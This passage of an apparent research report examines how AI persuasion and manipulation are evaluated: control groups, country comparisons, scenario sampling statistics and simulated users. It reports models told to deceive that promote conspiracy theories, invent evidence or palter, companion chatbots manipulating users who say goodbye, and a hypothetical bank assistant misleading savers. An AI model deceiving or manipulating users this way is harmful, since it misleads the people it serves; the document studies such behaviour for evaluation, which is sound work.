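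People may also be less receptive on some subjects. Participants in the health experiments chose the complaint most relevant to them, and someone who has slept badly for years may trust her own experience over a chatbot's advice. Few people have comparable experience of choosing between a broad market fund and a technology fund. The study cannot separate this explanation from the first, because changing the subject changed both the model's replies and what participants already knew.

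The most important explanation to keep in mind when reading the table is that the health cards were unusually persuasive. An odds ratio depends on the control group as much as on the model. Suppose 40% of people change their minds after talking to the model. If 20% change their minds after reading the cards, the odds ratio is (40/60) ÷ (20/80) = 2.67. If 35% do, the odds ratio is only (40/60) ÷ (35/65) = 1.24, even though the model did equally well.

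In the raw counts, the cards strengthened the beliefs of 17% of eligible participants in finance, 47% in policy and 58% in health. A chat with the explicitly steered model did so for 49%, 56% and 59%, respectively. People in the health experiments were more likely to end up with a strengthened belief than people in finance, even though the model's odds ratio relative to the cards was 1.04 in health and 4.76 in finance. If the health cards had strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of participants, as the finance cards did, the odds ratio for health would have been about 7.

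The control group explains less of the difference between finance and health in flipped beliefs. The explicitly steered model flipped 65% of eligible participants in finance and 55% in health, while the control cards flipped 35% and 46%. Replacing the health control rate with the finance one raises the odds ratio for health from 1.42 to 2.26, which closes roughly half of the gap to the finance odds ratio of 3.44.

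This substitution assumes that the finance cards were weak. But people may seldom change an investment split by that much whatever they read, in which case strengthening the beliefs of 49% was a strong result. The study had no group that gave its view twice and read nothing in between, which would have helped to settle this. The researchers plausibly blame the cards, because the finance cards presented analysts' views, while the health cards presented enthusiastic or disappointed reviews from supposed users, such as one who was "out cold in 15 minutes" after taking a sleeping tablet.

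### Differences between countries

The country comparisons seem even more decisive. Akbulut and colleagues compared India with the UK and with the US on four outcomes in each domain, and the rates differed significantly in 22 of the 24 comparisons. British and American participants differed less often, in five of the 12 comparisons that the appendix lists. Indian participants were more likely to make both kinds of commitment in health and policy, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. The researchers infer that results from one country do not necessarily carry over to another.

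The inference is reasonable, but these tests do not show that the model is more persuasive in one country than in another, because they combine everyone in a country, including the people who only read the cards. Suppose 20% of participants in one country donate after reading the cards and 30% after talking to the model, and in another the figures are 50% and 60%. The combined rates will differ greatly, yet the model has added ten points in both countries. To test whether its effect varies by country, the researchers would need to compare the gap between chat and cards across countries.

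The scenarios also differed by country. Indian participants considered Indian policies, such as reforming farm subsidies, and chose between Indian funds with different expected returns. This made the tasks more realistic, but a gap between the Indian and UK results may come from the people, the scenarios or both.

### What the model is told to do

A system prompt can give a model a goal, tactics for reaching it, and limits on what it may say. The DeepMind experiments compared explicit steering, where the prompt gave the model a goal and tactics, with non-explicit steering, where it gave the goal without tactics and forbade deception. The effects on participants differed significantly in only three of 12 comparisons, although in the policy experiments the explicitly steered model used manipulative tactics far more often. Because only one prompt forbade deception, the comparison doesn't isolate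 the effect of adding tactics.

Contro and colleagues found a similar pattern in ChatbotManip's scripted dialogues. Chatbots asked only to persuade were manipulative almost as often as those told to use a named tactic, while those asked to be helpful rarely were. Telling the bank's assistant to "favour the bond" therefore does not create a neutral condition, even without any mention of manipulation.

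An instruction that limits what the model may say can have a much larger effect. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it, and then rated their belief again.

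The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that the team had retrained to remove its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when this model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, with a prompt that permitted lying. The results were nearly the same, with a rise of 11.9 points and a fall of 12.9. Removing the safeguards made the scenario look more extreme but changed the results little, because the ordinary model already complied with instructions to promote the theory in 97% of conversations.

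In the third experiment, the researchers told the ordinary model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It now raised belief by just 4.55 points when arguing for the theory. When arguing against it, the model lowered belief by 11.0 points, close to its previous effect. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracies fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

Some of this drop occurred because the model stopped following its instructions. In 14.8% of the conversations in which it was told to promote the theory, it did not try to, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief fell by an average of 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it had 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the drop largely to non-compliance, but their figures suggest a more even split. The earlier effect was about 12 points,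 and 64% of that is just under 8, so weaker arguments account for roughly 4 points of the drop and non-compliance for the other 3.

Even the truthful arguments misled people to some extent. The model could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that made them innocent. This is called paltering, and the savings assistant does it when it leaves out the charge for early closure. A scenario that bans false statements therefore tests a narrower kind of influence, and a model with a low result may still mislead people.

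In the fourth experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four leading models of the time, all given the same prompt, which allowed them to invent evidence. When told to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points. It followed the instruction in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and plainly refused in 15.6%. Because the choice of model can reverse the direction of the effect, a designer cannot assume that a prompt that makes one model deceptive will do the same to another.

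#### Other choices in the conspiracy experiments

Costello and colleagues recruited undecided people, whose average starting belief was about 55 out of 100 in the first experiment. This gave the model room to move them in either direction and allowed a fair comparison of the two. The results therefore do not apply directly to convinced believers or firm sceptics.

The result also varied between theories that would come under the same heading in a list of domains. Across the four experiments, people who heard the case for the theory that 9/11 was an "inside job" ended up an estimated 38.7 points further towards belief than people who heard the case against it. The gap for an alleged cover-up at Area 51, a US military base, was 18.3 points.

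The conspiracy experiments also used a different comparison from DeepMind's. They had no separate control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change in belief among people who talked to a chatbot about something unrelated. They therefore compared the conversation with hearing no argument at all, while DeepMind compared it with reading one-sided material. A model would tend to look more persuasive in the conspiracy experiments even if it performed identically in both.

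Finally, participants in these scenarios gave their second rating before hearing the other side from another source, so the measured rise in belief doesn't include the effect of any later correction. When the researchers afterwards told misled participants what had happened and had another instance of the model correct the false claims, belief in the first experiment fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Outside an experiment, some people will hear the other side from a friend or a search engine, but others never will.

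In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts about the theory before and after the chat. Arguments against the theory cut the share who would post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by at most 8.8 points, even with the models that had changed private beliefs the most. If the experiment had measured only posting, the models would have seemed far better at correcting people than at misleading them.

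### The task and the human opponent

Researchers can also compare a chatbot with a human persuader, rather than with cards or silence. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) did this with a quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. In their first experiment, 888 people answered ten two-option questions drawn from trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone, while others chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of 354 human persuaders. For each question, the persuader, human or AI, was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned it when the quiz taker chose their assigned answer.

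Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. The gap was 3.5 percentage points when the persuader argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when it argued for the wrong one. The overall gap of 7.6 points therefore depends on the share of questions on which persuaders argued for the wrong answer.

The result also depends on how much people already know. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so honest persuasion could raise accuracy by at most 29.8 points, while deceptive persuasion could lower it by up to 70.2. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it was honest and lowered it by 15.1 when it was deceptive. The deceptive effect was larger in points, but it was 22% of the possible drop, while the honest effect was 41% of the possible gain. Liu and colleagues suggest that future quizzes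 should use questions that about half of people get right on their own, so that both kinds of persuasion have equal room to change accuracy.

Claude's advantage also shrank as the quiz went on, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 on the tenth. In a one-question experiment, the advantage would have been about 70% larger than the average for the full quiz. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer against Claude's advice, they followed its later suggestions 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Quiz takers did not lose trust in human persuaders in this way. A persuader that lies on about half of the questions gives people many chances to catch it. The bank's assistant might mislead customers about one product and be reliable about everything else, so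 its influence could last longer.

The researchers then ran a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, replacing the forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. This experiment had no human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first experiment on the trivia and illusion questions that both quizzes contained. DeepSeek outperformed the humans only when arguing for wrong answers, which quiz takers chose 34.7% of the time with DeepSeek and 28.2% with the humans. The human rate had been 35.4% across all the questions in the first experiment, so leaving out the forecasts lowered it even though the people and their incentives were the same. It is probably easier to mislead someone about an event that has not happened yet.

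Liu and colleagues call the models' advantage "conditional rather than universal". One condition is how good the human persuaders are. Those in the study had a financial incentive but wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70. Being more persuasive than they were during an online quiz does not establish that a chatbot would outsell an experienced bank adviser.

### What a meta-analysis can explain

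Differences between published studies might show whether the task, the instructions or the comparison affects the result most. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared language models with human persuaders or human-written messages. The studies had 17,422 participants and yielded 12 effect estimates, one of them from the Claude quiz. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the models range from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

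The pooled difference between models and humans was 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so the models were about as persuasive as people on average. But the estimates differed a good deal, and about 76% of the variation between them was beyond what chance differences between samples would produce.

Hölbling and colleagues then looked for the source of that variation. None of the three factors they tested, which were the model, the domain and the format (a single message or a live dialogue), had a statistically significant effect on its own, but together they accounted for 82% of the variation between studies. In the combined analysis, live dialogue was 0.49 standard deviations more persuasive than single messages, compared with a difference of only 0.05 when format was analyzed alone.

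The combined result is weak evidence, as the researchers warn. They fitted six coefficients to 12 estimates, and a model that flexible can match almost any set of numbers. The studies also varied several things at once. All five estimates for GPT-3 models come from single messages, and all three for Claude come from live dialogues. The four for GPT-4 come from two political dialogues and two health messages. No two estimates differ only in format, so the 0.49 depends on assuming that the gap between health and politics is the same for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. The analysis also implies that GPT-3 models are more persuasive than GPT-4 when the other factors are held constant, which is hard to believe.

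Comparing a dozen estimates from studies that differ in every respect cannot reliably explain why the results vary. Experiments that change one feature and keep the rest the same are much more informative. Costello and colleagues added the accuracy instruction while keeping the same model and task, so they could attribute the smaller effect to the instruction with some confidence.

### The case for extreme scenarios

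Many of these scenarios are far from ordinary use. For example, few people ask a chatbot about conspiracy theories after someone has secretly told it to lie. Researchers still have good reasons to build such scenarios.

One reason to test with extreme scenarios is that serious failures may be too rare to find otherwise. Suppose a model invents a deadline in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations about savings. A tester would need about 30,000 of these conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. If a scenario with a hidden sales target and a hesitant customer raises the rate to one in ten, 29 conversations are enough. The failure is worth finding even at the lower rate, because a product with a million ordinary savings conversations a month would give about 100 customers a false deadline. The extreme scenario also produces enough examples for developers to study what causes the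 failure and test whether a change to the model prevents it.

Extreme scenarios also allow fair comparisons between models. Records of ordinary use are hard to compare because each product attracts different people with different requests. The fourth conspiracy experiment randomly assigned participants to models and gave every model the same permission to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 refused to mislead most participants, which mild instructions would not have revealed because they would have given the models little to refuse. However, the pressure can be too strong or too weak. If every model fails or every model refuses, the scenario no longer shows how they differ.

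A test that gives the model a dishonest goal is also useful in practice, because some people will deliberately write such instructions and a company that sells access to a model cannot choose all of its customers. The test imitates what a fraudster or propagandist would do and shows how much the model itself would resist.

None of this shows how often customers encounter the behaviour. As with ImpactBench's failure rates, that would require knowing how often the situation arises in real use, and an extreme scenario is designed so that it always arises. The conspiracy experiments did not measure how many deployed chatbots have instructions to lie, or how many people talk to those chatbots. The average change in belief under such instructions also doesn't show what an ordinary prompt would do, since the accuracy instruction alone cut GPT-4o's effect by more than half.

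Rankings may not carry over either. A model that refuses an open instruction to deceive might still flatter a user who wants her plan approved, while one that obeys every instruction might be honest when it isn't told to deceive. GPT-5.2 did well at resisting a dishonest operator (the business that writes the system prompt), but the bank would need a different scenario to find out how the model treats a saver without such instructions.

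A scenario can also be demanding without any hidden instruction, because it concentrates on a moment when the product's maker has something to gain. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) covers apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner. The researchers exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot, said goodbye and recorded the reply, collecting 200 replies from each of six platforms. They looked for tactics such as implying that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, or carrying on as though the user had never said goodbye. The share of manipulative replies ranged from 59% for PolyBuzz to none for Flourish. The comparison is useful, and it identifies a point in the conversation that developers might otherwise never have checked. But the 59% applies to replies to a typed goodbye after a short conversation between strangers. Users who close the app without saying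 goodbye never receive such a reply, and the replies may differ for those who have talked to the same companion every night for a year.

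## How many scenarios a general claim needs

Suppose testers run 2,000 conversations with the bank's assistant and find that it misleads the user in half of them. If all the conversations came from five scenarios, the testers know a lot about those five situations but little about any others. Results can vary widely between scenarios, as the finance and health experiments showed, so another five might well have given 40% or 60%. The usual margin of error for 2,000 conversations, about two percentage points either way, does not include this variation between scenarios.

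### Scenarios as a sample

The claim "this assistant misleads savers" covers many situations that nobody has tested. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* illustrates this problem by comparing two possible titles for one brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. Most researchers would choose the second title, even though it is a claim about thousands of words and the data cover only six.

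Psychologists call such materials stimuli and have known about the problem for decades. Wells and Windschitl (1999) recommend stimulus sampling, which means using several instances of a category whenever the instances might differ. The analysis then has to treat the instances as a sample. Statisticians call a factor fixed if the researchers care only about the cases they tested, and random if those cases stand in for a larger set.

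Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, point out that researchers routinely treat participants as a sample but seldom treat stimuli that way. In studies of implicit racial attitudes, for example, participants see photographs of particular Black and white people, and other faces might have produced other responses. Judd and colleagues show that ignoring either source of variation can seriously bias the results, and they recommend mixed models, which estimate both at once. Yarkoni, in *The generalizability crisis*, extends the criticism to tasks and research sites. He argues that many of psychology's general claims have no meaningful connection to the quantities researchers estimated.

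*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI evaluation, using a benchmark of mathematical word problems. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) proposes a mixed model in which test items and prompt wordings are random, because testers want conclusions about all the items and wordings they might have used. The AI model is fixed, because testers usually choose it deliberately and do not want to generalise to others. In the savings test, the scenarios would be random and the bank's assistant would be fixed.

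### The variance formula

Suppose there are k scenarios with n conversations in each. The score of conversation j in scenario i, which is 1 if the assistant misleads the user and 0 if it doesn't, is

score = μ + sᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean across the whole population of scenarios. The scenario effect sᵢ is the amount by which the rate in scenario i differs from that mean, and the residual eᵢⱼ is the variation between conversations within the scenario. If the scenarios are a random sample and the conversations are independent runs, then

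variance of the measured mean = σₛ²/k + σₑ²/(kn)

where σₛ² is the variance between scenarios and σₑ² is the residual variance. Extra conversations in the same scenarios increase n, which reduces only the second term. Extra scenarios increase k, which reduces both.

Suppose the overall rate in the savings test is 50% and the standard deviation between scenarios is 15 percentage points. The total variance of a yes-or-no score with a mean of 0.5 is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Scenarios account for 0.15² = 0.0225 of this, leaving a residual variance of 0.2275. With five scenarios of 400 conversations each, the variance of the mean is 0.0225/5 + 0.2275/2,000 = 0.0046. Its square root, the standard error, is about 6.8 points. The naive calculation, √(0.25/2,000), gives 1.1 points.

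The table shows the result for other designs. The last column gives the 95% margin of error, widened because the spread is estimated from a limited number of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Conversations in each | Total conversations | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 2,000 | 6.8 | ±19 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 20,000 | 6.7 | ±19 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 3.5 | ±7 |
| 50 | 40 | 2,000 | 2.4 | ±5 |
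| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.5 | ±3 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.1 | ±2 |

Running ten times as many conversations in the same five scenarios barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 2,000 over fifty scenarios cuts it by almost two-thirds. The naive figure is correct only in the last row, where every conversation has its own scenario. With five scenarios, 2,000 conversations estimate the overall rate about as precisely as 54 conversations that each use a different scenario.

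*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same split for benchmark questions that a model answers several times. In its example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and unlimited repetition cannot reduce it by more than two-thirds.

Experiments with people have the same limit. Westfall, Kenny and Judd studied statistical power, the chance that an experiment detects a real effect, in *Statistical Power and Optimal Design in Experiments in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli*. When every participant responds to every stimulus, recruiting more participants typically raises power only up to a ceiling, which may be low if there are few stimuli. In the DeepMind finance experiments, the British and American participants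 all saw the same pair of funds, so k was 1 for them. Recruiting more of them could not have shown how much the result depended on that pair.

### Choosing the number

The number of scenarios a general claim needs depends on how much results differ between scenarios and how precise the answer has to be. With fifty scenarios of 40 conversations each, the standard error would be 1.3 points if the standard deviation between scenarios were 5 points, and 4.3 points if it were 30. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many scenarios.

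A pilot test needs more than a handful of scenarios to estimate the spread. If five scenarios show a standard deviation of 15 points, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 43 points, assuming the scenario rates are roughly normally distributed. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers who have tested fewer than five independent models to treat their results as essentially descriptive and not to generalise beyond those models. The same caution is sensible when a study tests only a few scenarios.

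To find out which scenarios cause trouble, the bank still needs several conversations in each. With only one, the testers cannot distinguish a scenario in which the assistant always misleads people from one in which it does so half the time. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) likewise warns against judging a prompt by a single output, since another run may give a quite different one.

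The wording of the hidden instruction is also a sample, since the same instruction could be worded in many ways. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* cites findings that changes as small as letter case can drastically alter a model's output. Suppose results vary between equally reasonable wordings of "favour the bond" with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that each wording has the same effect in every scenario. A test with fifty scenarios and only one wording then has a standard error of about 8.3 points for a claim about such instructions in general. If each scenario has its own wording, the standard error is 2.6 points.

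Comparing two models usually takes fewer scenarios than estimating either model's rate, provided both models face the same scenarios. A scenario that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the scenario effect. Suppose two assistants each have the spread in the savings example, and their rates across scenarios have a correlation of 0.8. The standard error of the difference is about 2.0 points with fifty shared scenarios of 40 conversations each, compared with 3.4 points if each assistant gets a separate set of fifty. Miller therefore recommends analysing differences question by question whenever two models have answered the same questions.

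### Clustered intervals and ImpactBench

When observations come in related groups, a clustered standard error accounts for the similarity within each group. Miller calculated it for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. The clustered standard error was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 for the standard error that ignores the grouping. On MGSM, which repeats each mathematics question in many languages, the figures were 1.62 and 0.86. ImpactBench has similar groups, because it tests each metric with six related scenarios.

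Archiwaranguprok and colleagues dealt with this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already collected. They drew whole metrics. For the 12 negative metrics on emotional dependence, for example, each new sample contained 12 draws, with some metrics appearing more than once and others not at all. Each time a metric was drawn, all 60 of its conversations were included, six for each target model. The researchers did this separately for positive and negative metrics within each component benchmark, then recalculated the pass rates. They repeated the process 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

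The 53.1% pass rate on negative metrics has an interval from 50.4% to 55.6%. Treating the 20,940 conversations as independent would have given 52.4% to 53.8%, about a quarter of the width. The procedure also works well for comparing two models, because each draw contains the same metrics for both. GPT-5.6 Terra led GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.1 points on negative metrics, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.8, which is clear evidence of a difference. Its lead on positive metrics was 0.2 points, with an interval from −1.3 to 1.7, which is not clear evidence because the interval includes zero.

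Narrower claims are based on less data. The 16.3% pass rate on negative metrics for learning and skill development has an interval from 8.8% to 24.3%. A claim that one model uses pet names with users is based on six conversations built from three base scenarios, however large the whole suite is.

The bootstrap can only reuse variation that is already in the data. If applied only to the seven planning metrics that no model ever passed, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, because every draw would contain only failures, even though an eighth metric might have given a different result. The bootstrap also keeps the same component benchmarks in every draw, so the interval doesn't include uncertainty about which benchmarks belong in the suite. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues removed either of the two largest benchmarks, KORA or the Stanford taxonomy, Luna moved ahead of Terra on positive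 metrics. Terra kept its lead on negative metrics no matter which single benchmark they removed.

The interval leaves out variation from rerunning the simulated user or the judge, and it can't be used to detect an error that affects all the metrics alike. If the simulated user is pushier than real people in every conversation, the average may be far too low without the metrics differing any more from one another.

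### An undefined population

The variance formula assumes that the scenarios are a random sample from the population the claim is about. Miller treats benchmark questions as a sample from an infinite, unseen "super-population". This makes the mathematics possible, but the questions are usually not a random sample of anything. Experts write scenarios that they find important or easy to imagine, and a language model writes whatever its prompt and training make likely. A language model wrote ImpactBench's scenarios, and their purpose is to provoke failures.

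The nearest thing to a population here is the set of scenarios that the same model would write from the same prompts. Testing more of them would give a more precise average for that set, but that average may be far from the average for customers. Suppose the bank's assistant misleads 10% of customers who ask about savings, but 50% of simulated users in scenarios designed to provoke misleading answers. Going from 50 scenarios to 5,000, with 40 conversations in each, would narrow the testers' result from 50% plus or minus 5 points to 50% plus or minus half a point, still far from the 10% rate among customers.

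The test data cannot show which population is the right one. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (2017), an econometrics paper, explains that clustered standard errors assume the population of interest includes clusters that are not in the sample. Researchers have to use their knowledge of the study's design to decide whether it does. In the savings test, the correct standard error is 6.8 points for a claim about savings conversations in general, if the five scenarios are a random sample of them, and 1.1 points for a claim about those five scenarios alone.

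### What testers can do about it

In *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis*, Braver and Braver (2022) welcome the attention to generalizability problems but think pessimism is unwarranted. AI testers can do better than write a few scenarios and hope they are typical.

The testers can begin by defining the population. The bank might choose conversations in which a customer compares two of its savings products and gives enough facts to show which suits her better. The testers can then decide whether a scenario belongs and look for a source to sample from. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of when simulated users treat a chatbot as having a mind, uses 100 scenarios from an existing set of 969 opening messages. The researchers chose half to represent ordinary use and half to represent requests for personal guidance. They excluded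 messages that did not open a conversation, presupposed a relationship with an AI or contradicted one of the user descriptions, and they clustered their standard errors by scenario. A reader can see from the selection criteria what kind of opening the results might extend to. But the 969 messages come from a benchmark designed to test whether assistants encourage intimacy, dependence or prolonged use, so even a random draw from them would not represent everything people ask a chatbot.

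If no such list exists, the testers can build a grid of features, as vignette researchers do. For the savings test, they might use four sums of money, three dates by which the customer may need it, three levels of financial experience, three gaps between the interest rates, and either advice from a relative or none. That makes 216 combinations, from which they could draw fifty at random. Yan and colleagues sampled from a larger grid of 8,400 combinations, made from 14 user conditions, six assistant conditions and 100 scenarios. They put the combinations in random order and ran the first 1,800 with each pairing of models.

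Random sampling from a grid justifies using the formula for that grid, and it prevents designers from picking only the most dramatic cases. However, the grid contains only the features the designers thought to include. Random sampling also gives a rare combination of features the same chance of selection as a common one, so the average needs reweighting before it can describe the bank's customers.

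Testers should also hold some scenarios back. If developers revise the assistant's instructions until it passes all fifty scenarios, they may have fixed only those fifty. A fresh set shows whether the improvement carries over. Yan and colleagues took a similar precaution with the software that labelled their messages, splitting its training and test data by scenario. Had they split conversations at random, the software might have scored well by learning features of scenarios it had already seen. Held-out scenarios from the same writer may share that writer's blind spots, so it is better to have someone else write them or to hold back a whole type of situation, such as conversations with recently bereaved customers.

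The remaining option is to claim less. "In these five scenarios, the assistant misled the user in about half of conversations" requires no assumption about a wider population. But *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* quotes the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman, who complained more than 50 years earlier that many studies of verbal behaviour would have little scientific point if their conclusions applied only to the words tested. In product testing, though, a narrow finding can be enough to act on. If the assistant invents a deadline in a single realistic scenario, the bank has a fault to fix, and that one case is enough to refute a claim that the assistant never invents deadlines.

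## Simulated users compared with real people

Comparing ten assistants on fifty scenarios takes 20,000 conversations if each assistant has forty conversations per scenario. Few evaluators can recruit enough people for that, so simulated users usually take their place. How well the results apply to real customers depends on how closely the simulated users behave like them.

### Why evaluators simulate users

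Testers use simulated users mainly because collecting conversations from real people takes so long. For *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) collected 2,124 conversations from 146 people, who each spent two to three hours on them. A language model can produce as many in much less time, without anyone handing over private data. Simulated users also make a test repeatable. If the bank rewords its assistant's instructions, the testers can rerun all fifty scenarios the next morning with users who have no memory of the first round.

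Simulation also allows experiments that would be impossible or unethical with people. Yan and colleagues gave some simulated users attachment anxiety (roughly, a fear of rejection in close relationships), which researchers can't randomly assign to real people. In some conversations, they paired a distressed user with an assistant told to put the user's comfort first and not to redirect them to friends or professionals, which would be unethical to do with a real person in distress.

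Simulated users have two roles. They write the user's side of the conversation, which affects the target model's measured propensity. Some evaluators also use them in place of human participants when measuring efficacy, for example by asking the simulated saver at the end whether she would now choose the bond. The model simulating the user might perform one role well and the other badly. It could ask the questions that savers ask and still be persuaded by arguments that would not persuade a real saver.

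### Customer-service tasks

The largest direct comparison uses tau-bench, a benchmark for AI agents that handle customer service for an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer, with instructions such as to book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent can look up and change records, and software then checks whether the database ended in the right state. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer across all 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, keeping the agent the same.

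The researchers scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on six measures and averaged the scores. Four measures cover behaviour: communication style, how users give information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. To score each feature of behaviour, the researchers took its rate among real people and its rate in the simulator, divided twice the smaller rate by the sum of the two, and multiplied by 100. If people were polite in 20% of messages and a simulator in 60%, the simulator would score 2 × 20 ÷ 80 × 100 = 50. The other two measures compare real and simulated users on how often the agent succeeded and how they rated it afterwards.

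The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The simulators were too cooperative and too similar in style. They tended to supply all their information at the start, and when the agent made a mistake, they quietly tried something else instead of complaining. They also rated the agent too generously. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and the agent's overall quality by 18%.

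Some simulators got the agent's success rate about right while sounding quite unlike real customers. When GPT-4o played the customer, the agent's success rates differed from those with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, compared with 8.1 points between groups of people. This is more reassuring for tests of whether an agent can book flights than for tests of manipulation, where the conversation itself is the data.

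*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of the shop tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The set included three tasks at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often the agent succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer. The simulated success rates were too low on some tasks and too high on others. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulator, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people.

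Part of the first error may come from how the tasks were selected. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Some of the tasks labelled impossible were therefore probably just hard, and would have looked easier in a second set of runs with the same simulator. The overestimate on the moderate tasks is harder to explain this way, because 60% is a less extreme result.

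The simulator also matched some groups of people more closely than others. For white speakers of Standard American English, success rates with people and with the simulator differed by 11.7 percentage points on average. For Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, the gap was 20.3 points. The agent also served them worse, succeeding in 39.4% of conversations, compared with 50.6% for the white speakers. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the gap was 18.9 points for Indians and 13.0 for speakers of Standard American English. A bank that tests its assistant only on simulated customers may therefore get less accurate results for groups the assistant serves poorly.

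### Everyday conversations

People in the tau-bench studies acted out instructions, so to some extent they were simulating customers too. Two papers from May 2026 instead use logs of conversations that people had with chatbots for their own purposes. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, took 1,000 such conversations from 16 domains, including health, travel and job applications. They summarised each user's task in a sentence, gave the summary to seven simulators, and compared the resulting conversations with the originals.

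Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Six of the seven simulators wrote between 309 and 2,102, and the seventh, trained on real user messages, wrote 90. Simulated users also revealed more about their supposed relationships and plans, expressed more joy and gave much more positive feedback. The simulators all talked to GPT-4o-mini and the real users had not, which may explain some of the extra praise but is unlikely to explain why simulated users volunteered so much about themselves.

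*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing. A language model described each user's behaviour, such as how they made requests and gave feedback. Software then sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. If real and simulated users behaved alike, their descriptions would fall into each cluster at the same rate. The researchers measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

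Two sets of real users with similar goals diverged from each other by 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best simulator for coding, diverged from real users by 0.246 for coding, about nine times as much, and by 0.466 for writing, about 23 times as much. One small model did better on writing (0.411), but its developers had trained it on the same collection of conversations that the test data came from.

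This kind of comparison detects problems that rating conversations one at a time would miss. If every simulated user is polite, articulate and patient, the set is unrealistic even though each user could be a real person. The missing users, such as those who misread a figure or lose interest halfway through, may be the ones who matter most in a test of influence. Project experts found most of ImpactBench's simulated users realistic, which may well be true of each one without being true of the set.

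Wang and colleagues found both differences and similarities between simulated and real users who planned trips, meals, gifts and courses of study with an assistant. People usually worked step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, except when choosing gifts. The groups also differed in feedback and language style. But they were similar in whether they explored one idea in depth or several in turn, and in how useful the conversations were.

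These studies all mostly test help with tasks, and none measures whether an assistant manipulates its user or changes the user's beliefs. They are still relevant because the way a user talks affects an assistant's opportunities to do either. A simulated saver who gives all her information at the start will mention the deposit for her flat in her first message, so an assistant that recommends the bond has already been told that she may need the money. A real customer might mention the deposit only after hearing the recommendation. The assistant would then have to choose between correcting its recommendation and defending it, and the simulated conversation doesn't test that choice.

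### Manipulative cues

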